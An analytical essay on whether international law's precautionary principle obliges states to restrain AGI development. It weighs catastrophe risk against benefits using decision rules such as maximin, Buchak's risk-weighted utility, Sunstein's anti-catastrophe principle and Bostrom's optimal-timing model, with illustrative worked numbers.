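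Lawyers might do better to start from the duty not to harm other countries. The International Court of Justice traces its environmental version of this duty to *Corfu Channel*, a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. A lawyer could use that case to argue, without treating AGI as a kind of pollution, that the United States must not let companies on its territory endanger other countries. A court would still have to extend the case a long way, because the mines were a known danger that Albania had failed to warn anyone about.

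### Is the threat from AI serious enough?

A threat of serious or irreversible damage usually triggers precaution. Druzin and colleagues compare the warnings of AI experts with those of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991 that these states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The evidence that people were changing the climate was weaker then than it is today.

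This step of the argument is fairly strong. ITLOS asked only for "plausible indications of potential risks" for due diligence, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence beyond expert opinion. The threat need not be extinction, since mass deaths would also be serious and irreversible.

The climate cases are less helpful for deciding how much states must do. The International Court of Justice set a "stringent" standard of care for climate change after finding the risk "indisputably established", and the risk of extinction from AGI is not established in that way. A lawyer can use these cases to argue that states must take the danger from AGI seriously, but the cases do not establish that states must take equally strict measures against it.

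### Must states act, or may they?

Druzin and colleagues point out that the Rio Declaration uses mandatory language ("shall not"). But it only prohibits using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government could still postpone AI regulation to stay ahead of China.

Some authorities go further. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued that precaution could oblige states to act. Trouwborst limits precaution to the environment, but thinks states must act there whenever they have reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm. ITLOS held that a state sponsoring a mining company would fail in its duty if it ignored plausible risks. In a case on electronic cigarettes, the EU's highest court held that lawmakers had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible health risks.

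Others treat the precautionary principle as permission to regulate. The international lawyer James Crawford wrote that it can be read as justifying regulation when there is no clear evidence about a risk. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government may base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

If a country banned an AI model and a trading partner complained that the ban was an illegal trade barrier, precaution might help the country defend itself, but it would not oblige any other country to ban the model. The defence can also fail. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the WTO's Appellate Body held that precaution did not override the ordinary interpretation of the trade agreement, and the EU lost the case.

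The rulings that impose a duty mostly involve states that were already responsible for the activity under a treaty or EU law. For AGI, the right to life is the most promising source of a similar responsibility.

### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. Human rights law generally binds states rather than companies, but a state must also protect people from what companies do. In 2019, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The committee's examples include industrial accidents, disease and gun violence, so the duty extends beyond the environment. Someone can therefore argue from this duty that states must regulate AGI, and doesn't first have to prove that precaution applies to every technology.

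Governments would find it hard to claim they never foresaw the danger. In 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The US government's AI research plan that year also mentioned an existential risk from AGI.

Courts have been reluctant to hold states responsible for uncertain dangers. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. Druzin and colleagues reply that this test applies to police protection of individuals, and that the court takes a broader approach to dangerous activities. They cite *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a case about a waste site near people's homes. In that case, however, experts had warned the authorities about methane at the site, and the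 court ruled after an explosion there had killed people. Judges would have much less evidence in a suit over an AGI that did not yet exist.

Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats that rising seas might pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. This shows that the committee can consider a threat that is not imminent. But it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because the country still had time to protect the islanders. A government could make the same argument about AGI for as long as it believed it had time to prevent harm.

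It could also claim that the right to life is a reason to build AGI. The UN's cultural and scientific agency, UNESCO, encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect that right. The strength of this defence depends largely on how many lives AGI would save and how many people would die while waiting for it.

### Who has to prove that AI is safe?

Critics of AGI would have a much stronger case if international law required developers to prove that it was safe. The World Charter for Nature comes close to this for activities that people do not fully understand, but it is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty.

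In 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine its case against French nuclear testing. Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued for shifting the burden of proof to the party causing a danger, because that party may hold most of the information about it. The same is true of an AI company with an unreleased model. But he was writing in dissent, so his opinion is not the court's ruling.

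The court took the opposite view in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Argentina had complained about mills that Uruguay authorised on the river between them. The court accepted that precaution might help it interpret the two countries' treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. They still argue that the law should require governments to withhold authorisation from AI products until people "fully" understand the products' potential adverse effects. No developer could meet that standard with today's models, so it would work as a ban.

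*Pulp Mills* has limited reach because it was about what one state must prove when it sues another. Bolivia would have to prove its case if it sued the United States over AGI, but Congress could still make American developers prove that their models were safe before releasing them. States can also shift the burden by treaty. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic required countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste to report studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous.

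### What "cost-effective" means

The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", meaning the cheapest ways to achieve a chosen goal. The term does not imply that states need to act only if the benefits exceed the costs. That condition would call for a cost-benefit analysis, which is also used to judge whether the goal is worth the expense.

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from escaping during tests. It could carry out inspections for $1 billion a year or close data centres at a cost of $50 billion. The inspections are more cost-effective. To decide whether preventing escapes was worth $1 billion a year, the government would also need to estimate how much harm escapes would cause and how likely that harm was. With AGI, nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability.

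Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle, and opponents of AI regulation often cite him. Druzin and colleagues point out that in *Laws of Fear* he also supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for risks that could be catastrophic and to which regulators cannot assign usable probabilities. He asks regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve their goals, but does not require a full cost-benefit analysis first. The European Commission similarly said in 2000 that judging whether a precaution is proportionate involves more than an economic calculation.

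The Rio Declaration does not determine how much safety to aim for, so a government deciding whether to cut a risk to 1% or to 0.01% still has to consider what people would give up for the extra protection.

### What states would have to do

If the argument succeeded, states would first have to assess the danger. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that states may now have to assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that could cause significant harm across a border. It found that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain. By analogy, a government might have to require a risk assessment before a company trained a much more powerful model, but it would have a lot of freedom in designing the assessment.

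States would also have to inform people. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate industrial risks seriously and tell the public about them.

Governments would have to share information with one another too. In 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to cooperate in exchanging information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. The United States and China might similarly have to tell other countries about dangerous AI incidents.

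Finally, states would have to regulate. In cases about dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has required governments to control licensing, operation and supervision, and to make the people in charge take practical safety measures. Governments must also investigate deaths and hold those at fault responsible. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ties the strictness of precaution partly to a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability, so under its approach the United States and China would have to do more than Bolivia.

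None of this bans AGI. States may choose how to protect people, and Druzin and colleagues do not prescribe a particular form of regulation. ITLOS applied precaution to deep-sea mining without forbidding it. Due diligence requires effort, not success, so a government could meet its legal duty even if a company on its territory caused a catastrophe. These duties would not give the Bolivian farmer a vote on AGI, although her government might have a right to information about the risks.

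### Who could enforce the duty?

A state could sue another at the International Court of Justice only if both had accepted the court's authority over the dispute, and neither the United States nor China accepts that authority for disputes in general. The General Assembly could instead ask the court for an opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. Such opinions do not bind states, but CAUL OER Collective's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* notes that states usually accept them as final and conclusive.

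Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights bodies, because these can already hear complaints and people have brought climate cases to them. This could work in Europe because the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against its member states, including Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

Enforcing a duty of precaution would be much harder in the countries with the most frontier developers. The United States has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the treaty. They add that being seen as violating human rights damages a government's reputation. The committee can put some reputational pressure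 on the United States because it periodically reviews each member's compliance with the treaty.

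## How to choose when one outcome is catastrophe

The law may require a government to take the danger from AGI seriously, but it does not specify how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a large and likely gain. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers several rules for this, and they can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same facts.

Suppose a government has two options. If it lets companies develop AGI now, there is a 90% chance of a result worth 100 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. If it restrains them, it gets a result worth 85 for certain. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance of catastrophe and people disagree about how much AGI would improve their lives.

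### One choice under four rules

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Developing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. That is higher than 85, so by this rule the government should develop.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of developing is 0 and the worst outcome of restraint is 85, so under maximin the government should hold back. The rule does not use probabilities, so the answer would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

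Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule that lies between these two, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that improvement. A cautious person might use the square of the probability as the weight. Developing then scores:

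0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81

Restraint is certain, so it keeps its full value of 85 and wins.

Buchak illustrates the idea with a choice of career. Someone could become a lawyer, with a 99% chance of a success she values at 1, or a musician, with a 10% chance of a success she values at 10. She values failure at 0 in either career. Music has the slightly higher expected utility, at 1 to 0.99. If she squares the probabilities, law comes out ahead, at 0.98 to 0.1. Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, because this person has only one life and may decide for herself how much to protect it from going badly.

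The philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin only under certain conditions. One is that people lack reliable probabilities, so his rule does not apply to this example while the odds are known.

The answers change when restraint becomes more expensive or more dangerous.

| Rule | Developing | Restraint worth 85 | Restraint worth 60 | Restraint worth 85 with a 2% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
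| Expected utility | 90 | 85 | 60 | 83.3 |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 0 | 85 | 60 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, squared | 81 | 85 | 60 | 81.6 |

If restraint is worth only 60, maximin is the only one of these rules that still favours it. A cautious person using Buchak's rule would develop AGI, because restraint now means giving up too much.

The last column allows for people dying in an engineered pandemic that AGI could have stopped, or for somebody building AGI in secret. Both options can now end in catastrophe, so maximin ranks them equally, even though developing AGI is five times as likely to end that way. Buchak's rule still narrowly favours restraint, by 81.6 to 81.

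The rules also differ in how much risk they allow. If restraint guarantees a value of 85, expected utility favours developing AGI when the chance of catastrophe is below 15%. With the squared weight, the limit is about 7.8%, and maximin allows no risk of catastrophe.

Squaring the chance of avoiding catastrophe roughly doubles the weight given to a small risk, so a 1% chance of catastrophe gets a weight of 1.99%. But the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Two people who disagree about AGI may therefore disagree more about the odds than about how cautious to be.

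### When it makes sense to look only at the worst outcome

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

It looks much better in an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein (2024) reports in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. One option will either give you $100 or get you shot. The other will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should take the second. Sunstein notes that the first might be better if you knew the $100 was almost certain.

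In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described the circumstances in which maximin is reasonable. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, turned his description into three conditions for a "core" precautionary principle:

1. People lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
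3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner later added that the threats must be realistic. When all these conditions hold, people should choose the option with the best worst case. He compares this to buying insurance, where people pay a modest sum to avoid ruin.

Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets the conditions. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic, and nobody knows how likely they are. Stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production, which is arguably a small loss by comparison. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that such a loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

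*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner has not captured what people mean by precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match their intuitions better. The objection is mainly to the word "core". Gardiner's advice for cases that meet his conditions could still be right even if he is wrong about what all precaution has in common.

### Does AGI meet the conditions?

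AGI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, since no estimate of the danger is reliable. But Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range can be enough to decide. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even without knowing the exact figure. Similarly, if people could be sure that the chance of catastrophe from AGI was below 15%, expected utility would favour developing it in the example, whatever the exact probability. They can't be sure, because Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% extends well above 15% and nobody can prove an upper limit.

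People sometimes try to avoid this difficulty by treating every possible outcome as equally likely, an approach Sunstein calls arbitrary. If the possible outcomes of AGI are success and catastrophe, each gets a probability of 50%. Splitting success into great and modest success lowers the probability of catastrophe to a third, even though nobody has learned anything about AGI.

The condition that people care little about further gains is the most disputed. Nobody who expects AGI to cure cancer would equate going without it to a 2% fall in income, and Nick Bostrom thinks AGI could greatly lengthen people's lives. In the worked example, restraint gives up 15 points out of 100, which someone could reasonably call a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. That is much harder to say if restraint is worth only 60 points and people give up 40.

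Supporters of restraint can reply that people would get most of the gains later, once developers know how to build AGI safely. If so, people lose only what AGI would have given them during the wait. The condition is therefore easier to meet for a short delay than for a permanent ban, though people who die in the meantime would get none of the later gains.

Aldred, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a bolder reply: he interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone can then want a cure for cancer very much and still satisfy the condition, because no cure makes up for extinction. This view is plausible when extinction is certain, but much less so when it is only possible. Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for what AI might do. Aldred's view would require turning down the same benefits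 even at a risk of one in a million, as long as the threat still counted as realistic.

People can also account for missed gains without using probabilities by applying minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what they got and the best they could have had. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, successful AGI 100 and restraint 85. People who developed AGI and met catastrophe would have a regret of 85, while people who held back when AGI would have gone well would have a regret of 15, so the rule favours restraint. If restraint is worth 60, the regrets are 60 for developing and 40 for restraint, and the rule still favours restraint. Below 50, it favours developing. So even complete ignorance of the odds does not require people to choose safety regardless of what they give up.

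One of Gardiner's conditions is that the alternative to caution could have an unacceptable outcome. Extinction clearly meets this condition, and most people would say permanent disempowerment does too. But Gardiner's conditions also assume that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Restraint guarantees this only if it carries no comparable danger, and a pause that left the most reckless developers in the lead would not meet that condition.

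Gardiner's principle therefore gives good reason for restraint to those who believe that the gains from AGI can wait and that waiting is fairly safe. It gives much less reason to anyone who doubts either claim, and disagreement over these claims is a large part of the dispute about AGI.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, question whether Rawls's reasoning can guide policy at all. Rawls imagined one decision-maker choosing once between two clearly defined options. Climate policy involves many governments, and nobody knows in detail what a carbon-free energy system would look like. A government that acts too strictly may lose an election to opponents who reverse its policies, or drive polluting industries abroad.

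Restraint in building AGI could mean anything from stricter testing to a worldwide ban, and each version would have a different worst case. An American ban that sent researchers to a country with weaker rules might do more harm than strict testing at home. It makes little sense to ask whether restraint has the least bad worst case without specifying who would do what.

### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

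In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) suggests that under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators who cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophic risk might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them.

Sunstein (2006) defended such precautions again a year later in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Sunstein adds that politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when they would have to pay for it now and its benefits would come much later.

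In his 2024 essay, Sunstein also writes that the principle runs into serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high costs and risks, sacrifice large benefits or possible "miracles", or create new risks of unknown probability. The essay *Maximin* goes further and calls maximin a bad idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. It allows some exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then support eliminating them anyway.

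A worldwide ban on AGI could run into all of these limits, because of the cost of enforcement, the loss of possible cures and the power of whoever enforced it. Requiring developers to test their models in more secure environments would cost far less, sacrifice few benefits and create hardly any new danger. The principle therefore strongly supports precautions like secure testing. Whether it supports a ban depends on how large the missed benefits and new dangers would be, and Sunstein does not offer a formula for comparing these with the catastrophe. He calls the final paragraphs of his 2024 essay a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

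### Choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown

If there is a range of reasonable attitudes to risk, a government deciding about AGI has to choose which one to use, and its decision puts other people's futures at risk as well as its own. Buchak argues that when we choose for someone else, we should assume they have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise.

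One of her examples is a driver who gives several people a lift to work and discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs their permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to make them late by stopping to fix the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk.

An obvious objection is that if a passenger can complain that the driver was too reckless, he should also be able to complain that she was too careful. Buchak admits that she does not know why the two complaints differ, but thinks the difference matches how people judge such decisions. She contrasts these decisions with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know. Caution is the default with risk, but neither chocolate nor vanilla is a default, so you may pick either on the slightest evidence.

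She does not think maximin is reasonable, because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well. She tentatively sets the limit at caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. This roughly corresponds to raising the probability to the power of 2.5 instead of squaring it. Developing then scores 76.8 in the worked example, worse than restraint if restraint scores 85, but much better if restraint scores 60.

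Buchak applies this to climate change with another set of invented numbers. Unlimited emissions carry a 5% chance of extreme warming, which would be worth −10,000 to future people, and a 95% chance of a result worth 500. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming to 1% but lowers the value of the good result to 0. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100 for cutting. Under the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, however, cutting emissions scores much better, at about −248 compared with −764. Nobody knows how much risk future people would accept, and Buchak concludes that governments should choose as if they were very cautious.

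Part of this argument applies to AGI. A developer in California doesn't know how much risk a farmer in Bolivia would accept, and he can't find out from polls of Americans. By Buchak's principle, he should presume that she is very cautious. Aaronson has said what risk he would take, so the developer could use that attitude when choosing for Aaronson, but not for the farmer.

Buchak's argument about future people is harder to apply to AGI. In her climate model, caution burdens present and future people equally, but a disaster would be ten times as bad for future people. There are at least as many future people and they have more at stake, so she gives their preferences at least equal weight. An AGI catastrophe, however, could kill the same people who hoped to benefit from AGI. The climate model fits permanent disempowerment better than extinction, because disempowerment would leave future people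 to suffer from it. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy could bring wonderful results for present people who like risk and terrible results for future people. Some of AGI's supporters and critics see the choice in close to this way.

Being cautious doesn't always mean holding back. Even a very cautious patient who will die within a year without a new treatment might want AGI developed in the hope that it provides one, because they have little to lose. Presuming caution supports restraint on behalf of people who have a good life to lose, but it gives no clear answer for people who don't.

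Buchak's argument also has a practical advantage over Gardiner's. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, she distinguishes caution about unknown probabilities from caution about bad outcomes, and argues that the second is the better basis for precaution. If she is right, the case for caution would not disappear once the risk was reliably estimated. A risk known to be exactly 5% would still call for more caution than expected utility recommends. But her attitude to risk only multiplies small risks by about two and a half, so if the risk were reliably estimated at one in a million, it would be very hard to oppose AGI on this basis.

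### One gamble or many?

A small chance of total loss becomes close to a certainty if people take it often enough. The statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors made this point in 2014 in an argument about ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. Suppose building and running powerful AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The chance that humanity dies out within a century is:

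1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 500 years it is more than 99%.

Repetition normally makes a gamble safer. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. If the choice is offered only once, a cautious person might take the $4. But over hundreds of flips the gamble will almost certainly average close to $5 each, so even a cautious person would take it. This works because a player who loses can flip again, but nobody can try again after extinction.

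The ruin argument does not require any special fear of risk. Suppose the government in the worked example faces the same choice three times, and a catastrophe reduces the value of every later round to 0. If it always develops, its expected utility is 90 + 81 + 72.9, or about 244. If it always holds back, it gets 255. Developing has the higher expected utility in a single round, but over three rounds always holding back is better than always developing, because a catastrophe also destroys whatever people could have had later.

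Whether AGI is a repeated gamble depends on what happens after the first success. Companies keep releasing more capable models, and there is little reason to expect them to stop at the first AGI. Each successor could bring new dangers, and so could each new company that learned to build one. If that continued for decades, the ruin argument would apply fully.

But AGI might be a single gamble, for instance if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. Compounding would then add nothing to the case against AGI. Buchak's arguments would matter more, because reasonable people's attitudes to risk differ most over a single choice with very high stakes.

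The risk could also fall as developers learn. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of extinction would never reach 2%. Developers who want to answer the ruin argument therefore need to show that the danger falls quickly, not just that it is small today. A long run without disaster would be weak evidence of this. Sunstein quotes a warning from Taleb and his co-authors that people may miss harm because their models leave out the part of the system that causes it.

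The same arithmetic can count against restraint. Suppose a world without AGI faces a 2% chance of extinction every decade from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and AGI would remove this danger. Over a century the risk adds up to about 18%, which is worse than a single 10% gamble. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a supporter of permanent restraint has to explain how people would reduce the remaining dangers. A supporter of a ten-year pause has less to explain, because a decade adds only 2%.

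### Can people take precautions and still make trade-offs?

A recent criticism is that precautionary rules conflict with even a minimal willingness to weigh risks against benefits. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that several versions of the precautionary principle contradict other sensible rules of choice. Defenders replied that his results did not cover deep uncertainty, where people can't say which of two outcomes is more likely, or choices between goods that people can't compare. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) shows that the conflict remains in both cases. He mentions slowing AI research as an example of such a choice, since it might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives.

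One of his results concerns a rule that compares options only by their total chance of catastrophe and treats them as equally acceptable if that chance is the same. Suppose two plans for AGI each carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment, and the second has a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should choose the second plan, but the rule allows either. A defender of the rule can fix this fairly easily by comparing the plans further when their total risks are equal.

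Stewart's other result is harder to avoid. The rule that people must reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe contradicts the claim that there is at least one case in which people may accept such an option for its benefits. The contradiction follows almost directly from the wording, so it does not prove that the rule is wrong. But the rule's defenders face an uncomfortable choice about which increases in risk count as sufficient. If an increase in the chance of extinction from 1% to 2% counts, they must reject it whatever the benefits, even if AGI would cure every disease.

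Stewart suggests making trade-offs first and taking precautions second. People begin with every probability the evidence allows, and keep only the options that would maximise expected utility under at least one of those probabilities. From these, they choose the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest.

Suppose the evidence allows any chance of catastrophe from 1% to 25%. In the worked example, the expected utility of developing ranges from 99 down to 75, while restraint is worth 85. Each option is best somewhere in the range, so both pass the first test. Restraint then wins because its lowest expected utility is 85, compared with 75 for developing. If restraint carries its own 2% risk of catastrophe, it still wins by 83.3 to 75, so this rule avoids the tie that leaves maximin unable to choose. But if restraint is worth only 60, it fails the first test, because developing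 is better throughout the range.

The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer the opposite order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second. Under their approach, people would choose a safe form of restraint even if it were worth only 60. This will appeal to those who think no gain can justify a risk of extinction. Stewart's order is more likely to persuade people who want to weigh the benefits, because it rules out any precaution that seems to sacrifice too much on every reasonable estimate of the danger.

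His rule still requires somebody to decide which estimates are reasonable. In this example, the answer depends on whether any estimate above 15% is reasonable. If the highest reasonable estimate is 10%, the expected utility of developing is at least 90, so restraint, at 85, fails the first test and the government should develop. If Amodei's upper figure of 25% counts as reasonable, the government should hold back.

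## What waiting would cost

Holding back looked attractive in many of these examples because restraint was worth 85 out of 100, but nobody knows its real value. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people overlook how much they lose by waiting, because they keep dying of disease and old age while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom is a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, and his paper is the most detailed argument against extreme caution.

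### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months left. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but the chances add up. Bypass surgery could kill him, but if it works he gains many healthy years.

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since people already die of disease and ageing.

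The surgery analogy fits some people much better than others. An 85-year-old woman with a failing heart is in much the same position as the patient, but a healthy ten-year-old has time to wait for a better surgeon. Building AGI would also be an operation on everyone at once, including those who refused it, and a fatal mistake would leave nobody to have children.

### Now or never

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy if:

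(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The result depends on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing, which nobody can test yet. If success added only 20 years, people would be comparing 60 years with 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

Even so, fairly small gains could justify a small risk. By this measure, a 3% chance of extinction, the AI experts' median estimate, would be worth accepting for about 15 extra months of life. Risk aversion also changes little when the prize is 1,400 years. A cautious person who squares the chance of success, as in the examples of Buchak's rule, would still accept a risk of up to 83%.

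This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence forever and cares only about people alive today. It is much less of a problem for those who want a temporary halt. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. For most people in this dispute, the choice is between launching now and launching later.

### How long to wait

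In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The model uses four numbers:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at one in 40, or 2.5%
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, about one in 1,400
- p₀, the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone
- g, the proportion by which safety research reduces that chance each year

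Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during the year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, and little more than 1% of people die because of the wait. The best delay is then 9.4 years.

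Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

When the risk falls by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
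| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, a year's wait removes half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that year. If it falls by 90% a year, it drops to about 1% within 1.7 years, and people gain little by waiting longer. Progress between these extremes favours the longest delays.

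In the top row of the table, "launch now" means accepting a 50% chance that everyone on Earth dies, because the risk is falling too slowly to justify waiting.

### The price of one year

A simpler calculation considers a single year's delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, or 0.8%. If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths, then counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it cuts the risk of universal death by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The required cut is smaller when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

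If the superforecasters are right that the risk of extinction is 0.38%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk. If the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right, safety research would have to remove about a quarter of the risk in that year to make the delay worthwhile. At 10%, the lower end of Amodei's 2023 estimate, removing a fourteenth of the risk would be enough.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay also depends on how many deaths AGI would prevent. If it prevented only a tenth of all deaths, a reduction of 0.08 percentage points would justify a year's delay.

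Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which he chose to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his model implies.

With the real death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about ten years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population will age during the delay. The assumption about ageing matters just as much, since Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 11 years for the same risk if success adds only 20 years of life.

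### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits that arrive far in the future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, 40 more years of expected life count as about 18 years, and 1,400 count as only about 33. If the choice is between building AGI now and never building it, this alone lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 97% to 44%.

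He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. Finally, he accounts for most people valuing a tenth extra decade less than the first. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
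|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding a life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding less value for later years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If AGI only makes lives longer, discounting favours a longer wait. If it would also make them much better, discounting can favour a shorter wait, because people want the better life soon. But with the 3% discount rate and the risk falling by a tenth each year, no improvement in quality of life, however large, could justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. When the improvement is very large, people care mostly about their chance of getting it, and waiting improves that chance.

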